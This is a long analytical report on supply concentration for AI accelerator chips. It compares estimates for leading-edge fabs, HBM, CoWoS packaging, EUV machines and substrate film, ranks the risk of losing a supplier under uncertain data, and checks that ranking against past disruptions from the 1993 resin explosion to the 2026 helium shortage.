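As others reused the number, they gradually dropped parts of its definition. In a written submission to the US Commerce Department in April 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) correctly described it as capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres but left out the year. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Global fabrication capacity by region* (2022) kept the year in its heading. Statista's *Global semiconductor wafer fabrication capacity by type and location* put the figure in the present tense and changed "capacity" to "production", which depends on how busy the factories are.

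By 2024 the same two organisations had replaced that number with estimates for 2022 by Varadarajan and colleagues, who put Taiwan's share at 69% and South Korea's at 31%. Samsung had expanded in the meantime, but part of the change may come from the researchers' decision to leave out research lines and plants that start fewer than 5,000 wafers a month. The 2021 study doesn't mention such a rule.

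Process names affect the result too. Intel had renamed one of its 10-nanometre processes "Intel 7". Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* notes that the 2022 figures apparently still treated it as a 10-nanometre process, which kept it out of the advanced class. If the researchers had used the new name, the United States would also have had a share of that class.

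Other estimates for 2022 differ again. IDC's *Geopolitics, Chips Acts, and Splintering Supply Chains* (2024), which Intel's foundry business sponsored, put 84% of leading-edge capacity in Taiwan and 16% in South Korea. Evertiq reports a TrendForce estimate that Taiwan had 61% of foundry capacity at 16 nanometres and below, a much broader category than leading-edge. The WTO estimated TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's, at well over 85% of the most advanced chips.

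| Share | What it measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan 92%, South Korea 8% | Capacity for logic below 10 nm | 2019 | Varas and colleagues |
| Taiwan 69%, South Korea 31% | Capacity for logic below 10 nm, without small plants | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Taiwan 84%, South Korea 16% | Leading-edge capacity on 12-inch wafers | 2022 | IDC |
| Taiwan 61% | Foundry capacity at 16 nm and below | 2022 | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
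| TSMC well over 85% | Production of the most advanced chips | 2022 | WTO |
| TSMC more than 90% | Production of the most advanced logic chips | April 2024 | US Commerce Department, in News Made Clear |
| TSMC 75% | Revenue from all contract chipmaking | Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research, in News Made Clear |

Taiwan or TSMC comes first by every measure, but the choice of measure greatly changes how much backup there appears to be. If Taiwan's factories stopped, South Korea would have 8% of advanced capacity by the first estimate, 31% by the second and 16% by the third. A planner who needed a quarter of normal output would therefore call Taiwan a single point of failure by the first and third estimates but not by the second. In practice, even 31% would help little in the first year.

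The 2019 figure was still in use in August 2026. Akimitsu lists "92% (Taiwan)" for leading-edge fabrication in a table whose note describes all the entries as 2025 market figures, but cites a 2021 Georgetown study as the source. By 2025, factories in Arizona and China were also making chips in this class, while the old split assigned all production to Taiwan and South Korea.

The meaning of "leading-edge" has also changed. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) uses it for processes of 5 nanometres or smaller and calls anything below 10 nanometres "advanced". Volume production at 5 nanometres began only in 2020, so the 2019 figure can't cover it. Taiwan may well have about 92% of 3-nanometre capacity today, but showing that would require newer evidence.

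### What each source covers for AI chips

The table below classifies each source's data on each main node as observed, estimated or unknown. "Observed" means a company or government has reported an actual count or amount, even if only as part of a broader total. "Estimated" means someone has calculated or judged a figure for the node. This includes a supplier's claim about its own share. "Unknown" means the source leaves the node out or groups it with dissimilar products.

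TSMC and ASML are the best documented suppliers because their filings are unusually detailed. TSMC reports its revenue by process every quarter, and ASML reports how many EUV machines it sells. Planners have to rely almost entirely on estimates for packaging and materials. The table has no column for stocks or replacement times because nearly every entry would be "unknown". Compulsory government surveys could fill some of these gaps.

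| Node | Fab databases | Customs statistics | Company filings | Market research and academic datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Unknown | Unknown | Observed: vendors' revenue | Estimated: shares by type of tool |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Estimated: capacity by plant | Unknown: mixed with other chips | Observed: TSMC's revenue by process | Estimated |
| HBM | Unknown: mixed with other memory | Estimated: from South Korea's national code | Observed in part: some makers' HBM sales | Estimated: quarterly shares |
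| CoWoS packaging | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: no regular capacity figures | Estimated |
| New EUV machines | Unknown | Unknown: mixed with other tools | Observed: ASML's unit sales | Observed: ASML is the only maker |
| EUV service and parts | Unknown | Unknown | Observed in part: service and upgrade revenue combined | Unknown |
| EUV resist | Unknown | Unknown: mixed with photographic chemicals | Unknown: part of larger businesses | Estimated: often for all advanced resists |
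| Substrate film | Unknown | Unknown: mixed with other plastics | Estimated: Ajinomoto's own share claim | Estimated: often from the same claim |
| Suppliers beyond tier 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Observed in a few cases, such as Zeiss's mirrors for ASML | Mostly unknown |

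## Ranking with incomplete data

A planner can still rank suppliers when most of the figures are known only as ranges. This worked example covers five nodes: chip design software, HBM, advanced packaging, new EUV machines and the insulating film in substrates. The planner wants to protect world production of AI accelerators in 2027 and 2028. For each node, the planner estimates how many months of planned output would be lost if its largest supplier stopped at the start of 2027.

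### Recording each share with a date and a grade

The planner first records each supplier's share as a range, with its source, its date and one of Akimitsu's four confidence grades (measured, derived, modelled or proxy).

Even the identity of the largest HBM supplier is uncertain. The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's estimates that SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 50% in the second, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the brokerage Bernstein thinks Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion.

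Bernstein worked this out from South Korean export statistics by matching each province that exported HBM with the company that produces there. In Akimitsu's terms this is a proxy, because exports stand in for sales. Exports from SK Hynix's provinces nearly doubled in September, so delaying a shipment by a week could have changed the quarter's result. Counterpoint seems less sure of the change. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, says the firm expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. The Swiss bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will have a 41% share that year and SK Hynix 39%, measured by memory capacity shipped. Whichever company leads, its share falls within a range of 41–58%.

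For packaging, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, made two forecasts in 2025 that imply different shares for TSMC. It expected other companies to have 28% of the world's capacity for CoWoS and similar methods in 2026, which leaves TSMC with 72%. It also expected about 8% of 2025's high-end accelerators to use other companies' packaging, which leaves TSMC with about 92%. SemiMedia (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would process 510,000 of the 595,000 wafers Nvidia needed in 2026, or 86%.

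The 72% figure is probably too low by now. DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and thought a shortage unlikely. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) reports a newer estimate of 130,000–140,000 a month, with supply still about 20% short of demand. If TSMC's capacity grew steadily through the year and the other companies' capacity matched the old forecast, TSMC's share would be about 77%. This figure should be graded "modelled" rather than "derived" because it is calculated from estimates.

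Design software has better revenue data, because vendors report their revenue in confidence to an accounting firm, which totals it for their trade group, the ESD Alliance. ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026) puts the industry's revenue at $5.75 billion for the quarter, up 12.7% in a year. That implies about $5.1 billion for the first quarter of 2025, and ESD Alliance (2026) gives $5.47 billion for the fourth, so revenue for the whole year was roughly $21 billion. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together earned about $15.7 billion in 2025, which is about 74% of the ESD Alliance's total and 87% of the $18 billion market that Kundojjala and colleagues use. Both published shares for the top three, 74% and over 85%, therefore look right for the markets they assume.

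But the total doesn't show how much depends on one vendor. The ESD Alliance withholds individual companies' figures and takes extra care with categories where few companies report, the ones a planner most wants to see. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025) forecasts shares of 32% for Cadence, 30% for Synopsys and 13% for Siemens. But Synopsys has over 90% of timing sign-off, so losing it could delay from 30% to 90% of new designs.

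| Node | Supplier lost | Share | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys | 30–90% | 2025 and May 2026 | Modelled |
| HBM | SK Hynix or Samsung | 41–58% | Early 2026 to 2027 forecast | Modelled |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 72–92% | 2025 forecasts for 2025 and 2026 | Modelled |
| New EUV machines | ASML | 100% | 2026 | Measured |
| Insulating film | Ajinomoto | 95–100% | Undated company claim | No grade fits |

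Ajinomoto's market share doesn't fit any of the four grades because the figure is the company's own claim, with no published method. A fifth grade for such claims would be useful, since several toolmakers' market shares are also self-reported this way.

### What a partial share says about concentration

Even an incomplete set of shares puts limits on the HHI. The lowest possible value is the sum of the squares of the known shares, which treats the rest of the market as countless tiny firms. The unlisted firms can add at most:

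largest possible addition = r × min(r, m)

Here r is the combined share of the unlisted firms, and m is the share of the smallest listed firm. Each unlisted firm is assumed to have a share of at most m. With TSMC at 90% of packaging, the index must lie between 8,100 and 8,200.

A planner can learn much less from a combined share for several firms. Akimitsu reports that five firms hold 90% of the market for silicon wafers. If their shares are equal, each has 18% and the index is 1,620, below the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. If one of them has nearly all of the 90%, the index approaches 8,100, about the same as for packaging. Knowing the largest firm's share would narrow this range a great deal. If it were 30%, for example, the index would be between 1,800 and 2,700.

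| Market | What is known | Possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | One maker | 10,000 |
| Insulating film | One maker has at least 95% | 9,025–10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC has 72–92% | 5,184–8,528 |
| HBM | Three makers, with shares from 58/21/21 to 41/39/20 | About 3,600–4,250 |
| Design software | Three vendors have 32%, 30% and 13% | 2,093–2,406 |

These ranges overlap only at the very top, so the planner can confidently rank the five nodes by HHI despite the poor data. But the HHI leaves out time, and adding time nearly reverses the order.

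### How often each node comes in the top two

The planner next adds ranges for time to recover and time to survive, and calculates lost output as the share lost multiplied by the difference between the two times. Nearly all of these times are assumptions, though some evidence helps to set them:

- **Packaging.** TSMC might restore production in 9 months. At the other extreme, replacing it would take longer than the two years in question, since SPIL's new lines need more than two and a half years even with Nvidia's money. I-Connect007 reports that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023 and should ease only slightly by 2027, although TSMC plans to add over 60% to its capacity.
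- **HBM.** Counterpoint expects most new memory factories to start only in 2028, according to 凤凰网, so the upper limit is again 24 months. The lower limit of 12 months assumes that rivals convert lines from ordinary memory. SK Hynix has already converted some capacity in the opposite direction, when its HBM4 was late to pass a customer's tests, as 권 reports.
- **Insulating film.** Ajinomoto might recover in 6 months. If it couldn't, rivals would need one to two years to qualify their film, and 18 months is the upper limit here. Substrate makers and their customers are assumed to hold two to six months' stock.
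- **Design software.** Finished designs would keep factories supplied for one to three years. After that, factories could continue making older chips, so the lost output here means new models that arrive late.

The calculation is different for EUV machines because a halt in deliveries would slow growth without stopping current production. If a new machine normally takes 6 to 12 months to add to the supply of finished chips, a complete halt would eliminate 1.2 to 2.6 months of planned EUV capacity by the end of 2028. Accelerator makers might lose a proportional share of that capacity, or none of it if they outbid phone makers.

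The planner then sets each uncertain quantity to its low or high value and tries all 16,384 combinations. The last column below gives the share of combinations in which each node causes one of the two largest losses.

| Node | Share lost | Time to recover, months | Time to survive, months | Lost output, months | In the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 72–92% | 9–24 | 1–3 | 4.3–21.2 | 83% |
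| HBM | 41–58% | 12–24 | 1–3 | 3.7–13.3 | 64% |
| Insulating film | 95–100% | 6–18 | 2–6 | 0–16.0 | 50% |
| Design software | 30–90% | 6–18 | 12–36 | 0–5.4 | 3% |
| New EUV machines | Grows with time | Over 24 | 6–12 | 0–2.6 | 0% |

EUV machines rank first by market concentration (HHI) but last by lost output. Packaging and HBM both outrank them on lost output, because the smallest loss in either one's range is larger than the largest loss in the range for EUV machines. If the ranges are right, this holds regardless of how likely each value is.

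The order of the top three is much less certain. The 83%, 64% and 50% depend on treating low and high values as equally likely and independent, and different assumptions would give different percentages. A simple list with packaging first, HBM second and film third would still be misleading, because film is in the top two half the time.

How the planner defines a node can affect the ranking more than any of these ranges. If ASML also stopped supplying parts and service, and 5% of the remaining machines broke down for good each month, chipmakers would lose about 10 months of their existing EUV capacity over the two years. EUV could then rank near the top. Packaging would rank lower if the planner considered the loss of one plant at a time. TrendForce counts ten advanced packaging facilities at TSMC. If they were equal in size, losing one for the whole two years would remove at most 2.1 months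 of output, less than the smallest loss in the HBM row.

### Which missing figure is worth paying for

A planner who can fund only one piece of research should study the quantity that could change the ranking most. To find it, the planner takes one quantity at a time, fixes it at its low value and then at its high value, and each time recalculates how often the node ranks in the top two.

| Missing figure | Range | Node in the top two at the low value | At the high value |
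|---|---|---|---|
| Film: time to recover | 6–18 months | 5% | 94% |
| Packaging: time to recover | 9–24 months | 66% | 100% |
| HBM: time to recover | 12–24 months | 48% | 81% |
| HBM: largest maker's share | 41–58% | 55% | 73% |
| HBM: time to survive | 1–3 months | 70% | 59% |
| Film: time to survive | 2–6 months | 55% | 44% |
| Packaging: TSMC's share | 72–92% | 80% | 86% |
| Film: Ajinomoto's share | 95–100% | 50% | 50% |

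The recovery time for film is by far the most valuable missing figure. If it is 6 months, packaging and HBM are almost always the top two. If it is 18 months, film is in the top two 94% of the time, packaging 67% and HBM 39%.

Market shares are the figures analysts publish most often, but they matter much less here. Knowing whether TSMC has 72% or 92% of packaging would move it by only six percentage points, and a more exact share for Ajinomoto would change nothing. A planner would probably waste money by buying another market-share report before asking how soon film production could resume.

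The value of a figure also depends on what the planner would do with it. If the planner can afford to protect three nodes, the order of packaging, HBM and film hardly matters, and the research money might be better spent on stocks of film. If the planner can afford to protect only two, the film's recovery time could determine which two to choose.

### Three suppliers with one input in common

The ranking so far treats the five nodes as separate and the suppliers at each node as independent. Reliability engineers have a simple way to test the second assumption, called the beta-factor model. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of a long outage in a given year, and a fraction β of that risk comes from an input that all three use:

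chance that all three fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)³

Here p is the 5% chance for one supplier.

| Part of each supplier's risk that comes from the common input | Chance that all three fail in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| 10% | 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
| 80% | 4%, or 1 in 25 |
| All of it | 5%, or 1 in 20, the same as one supplier |

Even if the shared input causes only a tenth of each supplier's outages, all three suppliers are about 40 times more likely to fail together than if they were independent. If it causes 80% of them, having three suppliers is barely safer than having one. A buyer couldn't detect this from each supplier's own record, because each supplier fails 5% of the time in every row.

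Three equal substrate makers would have an HHI of 3,333, which looks moderate compared with packaging. But if all three buy Ajinomoto's film, the relevant HHI for a film shortage is the film market's, which is at least 9,025.

Packaging companies share several dependencies, which matter in different emergencies. TrendForce reports that ASE, Amkor and SPIL attach interposers to substrates under licence from TSMC. An earthquake at TSMC's plants probably wouldn't stop them from using methods they already know, but a dispute over the licences might. Some chipmakers now want TSMC to ship finished wafers to ASE or SPIL for the entire CoWoS process. This would help if TSMC's packaging plants failed, but not if its wafer factories did.

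Intel's packaging is a more independent alternative, but it still shares some suppliers with TSMC's. In *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026), TrendForce relays reports that some orders are moving from TSMC to Intel's plants in Malaysia, and expects suppliers to both companies, including ASE, to benefit. A planner should therefore check who supplies the substrates and film for Intel's packages before counting Intel as a full backup.

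The five nodes also overlap. TSMC makes base dies for some of the newest HBM, so losing the whole company would affect memory as well as packaging. Restoring packaging alone would not end the shortage, so the planner should use the longer of the two recovery times.

### Inferring hidden supplier links

Testing for common dependencies requires knowing who supplies whom, and most of those relationships are private. *Helicase* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to map supply chains, describes three generations of methods for finding these relationships. The first predicts missing links from the pattern of known ones. The second extracts links from a fixed collection of news articles, company filings and safety data sheets. The newest uses AI agents to search the web for whatever information is missing.

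In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) used a language model to map relationships between firms in the chip industry. They started with about 21,000 companies and searched 170 million archived pages from their websites. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read the pages that seemed relevant and recorded which firms were suppliers, partners or owners of others. The resulting network had just over 1,300 firms.

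When the researchers compared the model's answers with those of human readers, its precision was 88%, meaning 88% of the pages it flagged did describe a business relationship. Its recall was 70%, meaning it found 70% of the pages that described one. An earlier method that used American company filings had 83% precision but less than 20% recall. The two recall figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different documents.

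The 70% recall covers only relationships that companies mention on their websites. Köse and colleagues also compared their supply links with S&P's commercial database. Among the firms that appeared in both, S&P listed 3,031 links and their network 1,692, with only 380 in common.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals live in a forest. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The same calculation gives the total number of supply links:

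estimated total = 3,031 × 1,692 / 380 ≈ 13,500

The two sources together contain 4,343 links, or about a third of that total. Removing the roughly 12% of links in the new network that may be false leaves the proportion nearly unchanged. The true total is probably higher, because both sources are more likely to include relationships that companies like to publicise. But S&P's records go back to 1996, and some of its links may have ended before the website data begin, which would make the estimate too high.

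*Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web–Knowledge–Web Pipeline* (2026) borrows a related tool from ecology, the Chao1 estimator, to judge how many suppliers a web search has missed. The estimator uses the number of suppliers found only once (f₁) and the number found exactly twice (f₂):

estimated number missed = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If a search found 12 suppliers once and 6 twice, about 12 more would remain undiscovered. A planner can use this estimate as a reason to keep searching, but it doesn't identify the missing suppliers or account for companies that never appear on any website.

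A dataset can omit an important company for a trivial reason. A technical fault left TSMC out of the web archive that Köse and colleagues used, so they had to collect its press releases separately. They noticed the gap because TSMC is so well known, but if the only maker of an obscure chemical were missing, its absence would go unnoticed.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains a common method for predicting unpublished links between companies. It scores two companies by how many trading partners they share, with more weight for unusual partners. This works fairly well for large firms with many known partners. But if a small company makes one chemical for one resist maker, and that link is missing from the data, the company has no known partners and its score with every possible customer is zero.

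Newer methods use neural networks that learn from the whole map. *InterCorpRel-LLM* (2025) reports that two of these networks were correct about 75–78% of the time when at least one of the two firms was in the training data. They scored much lower on a stricter measure that combines precision and recall, especially when neither firm was in the training data. A model that combined network data with text did better than models that used only one of the two.

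Accuracy of 77% is less useful than it seems, because real links are rare. The supply network that Köse and colleagues compared with S&P's has 999 firms and 3,407 links out of nearly a million possible ones. Suppose a method correctly classified 77% of the real links and 77% of the pairs with no link. It would find about 2,600 real links and nearly 230,000 false ones, so only about one in 90 of the links it predicted would be real.

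Finding a supplier is easier than proving it is the only one. Suppose a chipmaker buys a chemical from three suppliers, and a supply-chain map has a one-in-three chance of including each link. The map would show just one of the three 44% of the time, falsely suggesting a sole source, and none of them 30% of the time. It would also miss a real sole source two-thirds of the time.

Current language models are far better than GPT-4o-mini, so they would probably misread fewer pages, and they could trace a chemical through patents, safety sheets and job advertisements in several languages. *Helicase* aims to do this kind of search by combining scattered sources to find ingredients that no single document lists. But no model can read a contract that both companies keep secret, and websites rarely show how much a customer buys or how long it would need to switch suppliers. A planner should use these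 methods to decide whom to ask, and leave an inferred link out of the ranking until someone has confirmed it.

### Asking experts for ranges

Experts are likely to know more about recovery times than can be found in any public document. An engineer who has qualified three substrate films has a fairly good idea how long a fourth would take. But experts are often too confident, and a group discussion can lead them to agree without making their estimates more accurate.

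Structured expert judgement is a set of methods for dealing with missing data. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, each expert gives three numbers for every question: a middle estimate, a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. The experts also answer test questions about their field to which only the analyst knows the answers. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the right answer.

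Test questions for chip supply could include how long past qualifications took, or how many EUV machines ASML will sell next quarter. If an expert's ranges contained only five of ten answers, the analyst would have good reason to give that expert less weight, because someone whose ranges were 90% reliable would do that badly only about once in 600 tests. Researchers disagree about how much this weighting improves on a simple average, and ten questions is a small sample. The test is still worth running, if only to find out whether the group is overconfident.

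The planner should ask experts a specific question, such as how many months would pass before substrate makers again had 90% of the film they needed if Ajinomoto stopped all production and its customers cooperated fully. Asking "How vulnerable is film supply?" would tend to produce a score out of ten that nobody can check. Experts should answer alone first, then compare their reasons and revise their numbers in private, so that the most senior person doesn't determine the answer.

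Disagreement among experts should remain visible in the ranking. Suppose half of them expect film to recover in 6 months and half in 18, because they disagree about whether Ajinomoto could restart production elsewhere. Keeping both estimates gives film a 50% chance of being in the top two. Averaging them to 12 months would raise that chance to 72%, although no expert expects 12 months. If the experts later agreed after discussion that an 18-month recovery had only a 30% chance, film's chance of being in the top two would fall from 50% to 32%.

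Experts may also rely on the same source, so five analysts who all read the same TrendForce estimate are closer to one source than five. A supplier's engineers may be optimistic about how soon they could restart. A useful panel on film would include people from Ajinomoto, a competitor, a substrate maker and a chip designer. If those four groups still gave ranges as wide as 6 to 18 months, the planner would have to treat film as a possible top-two risk and budget for it.

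## Checking a ranking against past disruptions

The ranking of packaging, HBM and film rests mostly on assumed stocks and recovery times. Past disruptions provide some real figures for both. They also allow a more basic test, of whether market share is a good guide to danger. If it is, the events that removed the largest shares of supply should have caused the largest losses of production.

### Seven events since 1993

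The table covers seven events, three of which hit several inputs. The shares are those quoted at the time, mostly by companies, trade groups and the press. The last column covers only losses that became public.

| Input and year | Share affected | Known beforehand? | Stocks | How supply returned | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin for chip housings, 1993 | 50–60% of world supply | Apparently not | 1–2 months | Plant restarted after about 4 months | None visible |
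| Car microcontrollers, 2011 | Part of Renesas's 40% | Not to many carmakers | Weeks | Restart after under 3 months; other factories helped | Large |
| Silicon wafers, 2011 | About 25% of world supply | Japan's overall share, yes | 1–2 months | Plants restarted; rivals made more | Little |
| Resin for package substrates, 2011 | About half of world supply | Apparently not | Weeks | Plants restarted within about 2 months | Little |
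| Three materials for South Korea, 2019 | 44–94% of its imports | Yes, from trade statistics | 1–3 months | Japan granted licences; new suppliers | None reported |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Yes, by 2016 | Weeks to months | Other producers; recycling | None reported |
| Gallium, from 2023 | 99% of new metal | Yes, on a 2018 US list | About 2 months at US users | Recycled metal | None reported for AI chips |
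| Germanium, from 2023 | Largest producer; share uncertain | Yes, on a 2018 US list | Unknown | Partly through other forms of the metal | Unknown |
| High-purity quartz, 2024 | 70–90% of world supply | By specialists, but not on the US list | Months | Mines restarted within weeks | None reported |
| Helium, 2026 | About 30% of world supply | On a 2018 US list, later dropped | 2–3 months | Other producers, mainly American | None reported by November |

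Share is a poor predictor of lost output here. Gallium has the largest share in the table and an HHI of about 9,800, near the top of Akimitsu's scale, yet no accelerator maker has reported losing output for lack of it. The clearest loss was at the Japanese company Renesas, where the factory that stopped accounted for only part of a 40% share.

The table has only one large loss, so it can't establish what predicts trouble. Small losses would also be hard to see. World chip sales grew by about 29% in 1993, so nobody could have spotted a missing 1% or 2% in the totals.

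### How a month of stock can last longer than a month

On 4 July 1993 an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993) reported that the plant made more than half the world's supply of the epoxy resin used in chips. A month later Tech Monitor put the share at 60% and said most companies had one or two months' supply, and so did Sumitomo. The shortest estimate for restarting the plant was six months.

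The plant was running again by November, after about four months. Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* adds that fear of a shortage had meanwhile driven up the price of memory chips.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the escape. Buyers who lose 60% of their supply still receive the other 40%, so they draw down their stocks more slowly than they use the resin:

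time to survive = months of normal use in stock / share of supply lost

One to two months of stock would therefore last 1.7 to 3.3 months. Sumitomo's own reserve would delay the start of the shortage by one or two months. Together the stocks could cover 2.7 to 5.3 months, which might have been enough for the whole outage even if rivals had made no extra resin. This assumes that companies shared the stocks evenly, which they surely didn't, but it shows how a 60% loss could occur without a visible fall in output.

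Market share matters in this formula. Two months of stock lasts more than six months if 30% of supply disappears, but barely more than two if 95% does. The insulating film in today's substrates is the nearest equivalent to the 1993 resin, since it is also a cheap packaging material that one Japanese company dominates. But Sumitomo's rivals already made about 40% of the resin, while Ajinomoto's rivals have at most 5% of the film market. A planner who used 1993 to estimate a six-month recovery for film, which would drop it behind packaging and HBM, might therefore underestimate the risk.

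Stocks further along the chain can help too. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene stopped the two companies that mine high-purity quartz at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Manufacturers turn this quartz into crucibles, in which wafer makers melt silicon. A chip factory would run short only after the stocks of quartz, crucibles and wafers had all run down. One company restarted in about two weeks and the other later in October. The mines had escaped serious damage, so this was a brief interruption to power and transport, and we can infer little from it about the effects of losing the deposit for a year.

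### The car chips that nobody could swap

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 stopped Renesas's factory at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. Renesas made about 40% of the world's car microcontrollers, the small processors that control engines, brakes and other parts. Engineers had designed and programmed many of these chips for one part each, so a carmaker couldn't fit a competitor's chip without months of redesign and testing. Many carmakers also hadn't realised how many of their direct suppliers depended on Naka.

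Japanese car production in April was about 60% lower than a year earlier. Carmakers were also short of many other parts, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to chips.

Renesas first aimed to restart production in July. Its customers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help with repairs, and production resumed at the beginning of June. The company also moved some work to its other factories and to a foundry in Singapore. Deliveries returned to their old level only around September, so restarting production took about half as long as full recovery.

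The same earthquake stopped plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers, but chipmakers avoided a comparable loss because they had usually qualified wafers from more than one company and other plants could increase production. The two inputs differed in how hard they were to replace, which market share doesn't measure.

### Export restrictions in 2019 and since 2023

In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. Japan supplied about 94% of South Korea's imports of fluorinated polyimide (used in displays), 92% of its imports of photoresist and 44% of its imports of hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers). Korean chipmakers had perhaps one to three months' stock of hydrogen fluoride.

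Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported stopping production, but the reasons differed by material. Korean companies learned to make enough pure hydrogen fluoride that imports from Japan fell by more than 80% within about two years. Replacing Japanese EUV resist took longer, and Dongjin Semichem's version didn't pass Samsung's tests until December 2021. Resist kept arriving because Japan approved the first shipment after about five weeks and Samsung could also buy from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. If Japan had banned resist exports outright and blocked the Belgian supply too, Samsung could not have qualified a replacement quickly enough to keep its newest production lines running.

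China's controls on gallium and germanium have lasted much longer. China began requiring export licences in August 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban in November 2025. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a ban on sales to US military users remains in force.

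Hart and Funaiole write in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that the suspension had brought little relief by spring 2026. China's exports of unwrought gallium fell by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April. A maker of gallium arsenide wafers said it had not yet received any permits to export them to American customers.

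Yet *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026), shows that reported consumption by American factories rose slightly, from 17,800 kilograms in 2023 to an estimated 19,000 in 2025. Imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025. But imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about three quarters between 2022 and 2025. Most of that fall came in 2023, and China's controls began only in August of that year, so weak demand probably explains some of it.

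Recycling filled much of the gap. Hart and Funaiole found that the remaining imports came mainly from countries such as Germany and Japan, which recover gallium from chipmakers' waste. Most of that gallium originally came from China, so recycling can only delay a shortage. For illustration, if recyclers recovered 60% of the metal each time it passed through a factory, and no new metal were added, about 22% of the original amount would be left after three rounds.

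A permanent replacement looks feasible but slow. Schnebele estimates that countries other than China, Japan and Russia have about 100,000 kilograms of idle yearly capacity, five times what the United States uses. But some of those plants closed more than ten years ago, and Hart and Funaiole don't expect new projects to reach full output before mid-2027.

The evidence for germanium is worse. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that US imports of the metal fell by 67% in 2025, while imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55%. Combined imports of the two fell by about a quarter. The average metal price nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Some germanium goes into a gas used in chipmaking, but the US Geological Survey has published no estimate of total US consumption since 2021, so outsiders can't tell whether chipmakers faced a shortage.

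### Neon, and then helium

Many layers of AI chips are still made with older lithography machines, whose lasers use neon. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped production. GAO's *Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022) predicted that supply would fall and, citing a 2016 GAO report, said that about 70% of the world's neon came from Ukraine and Russia.

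The price of neon rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker reported halting production. Chinese and South Korean gas companies increased their output. The industry was also better prepared because neon prices had soared after Russia's first attack on Ukraine in 2014, and laser makers had responded by reducing the amount of neon their machines used.

Helium was a harder test because chipmakers were already running at full capacity. They use it to draw heat away from wafers, and no affordable gas works as well. Early in 2026, Iranian attacks halted gas production in Qatar, which supplied about 30% of the world's helium, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

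Forecasts of how the helium shortage would affect chipmaking differed widely. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* quoted the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth, who compared the coming shortage to a tsunami still far out at sea. But he also told Fortune (2026) that gas companies allocate scarce helium by importance, which favours chipmakers. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) forecast no immediate threat to production. Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, wrote in June that East Asian factories had almost used up their 60 to 90 days of reserves and would have to ration helium within three months.

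Oxford Economics was closer to the truth. In late June, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) reported that production was unaffected at Infineon and STMicroelectronics and that TSMC expected no significant impact. By July the United States had become the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that Qatar's supply was still missing. A chemist it interviewed had heard of no plant closures, but one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, had restricted deliveries.

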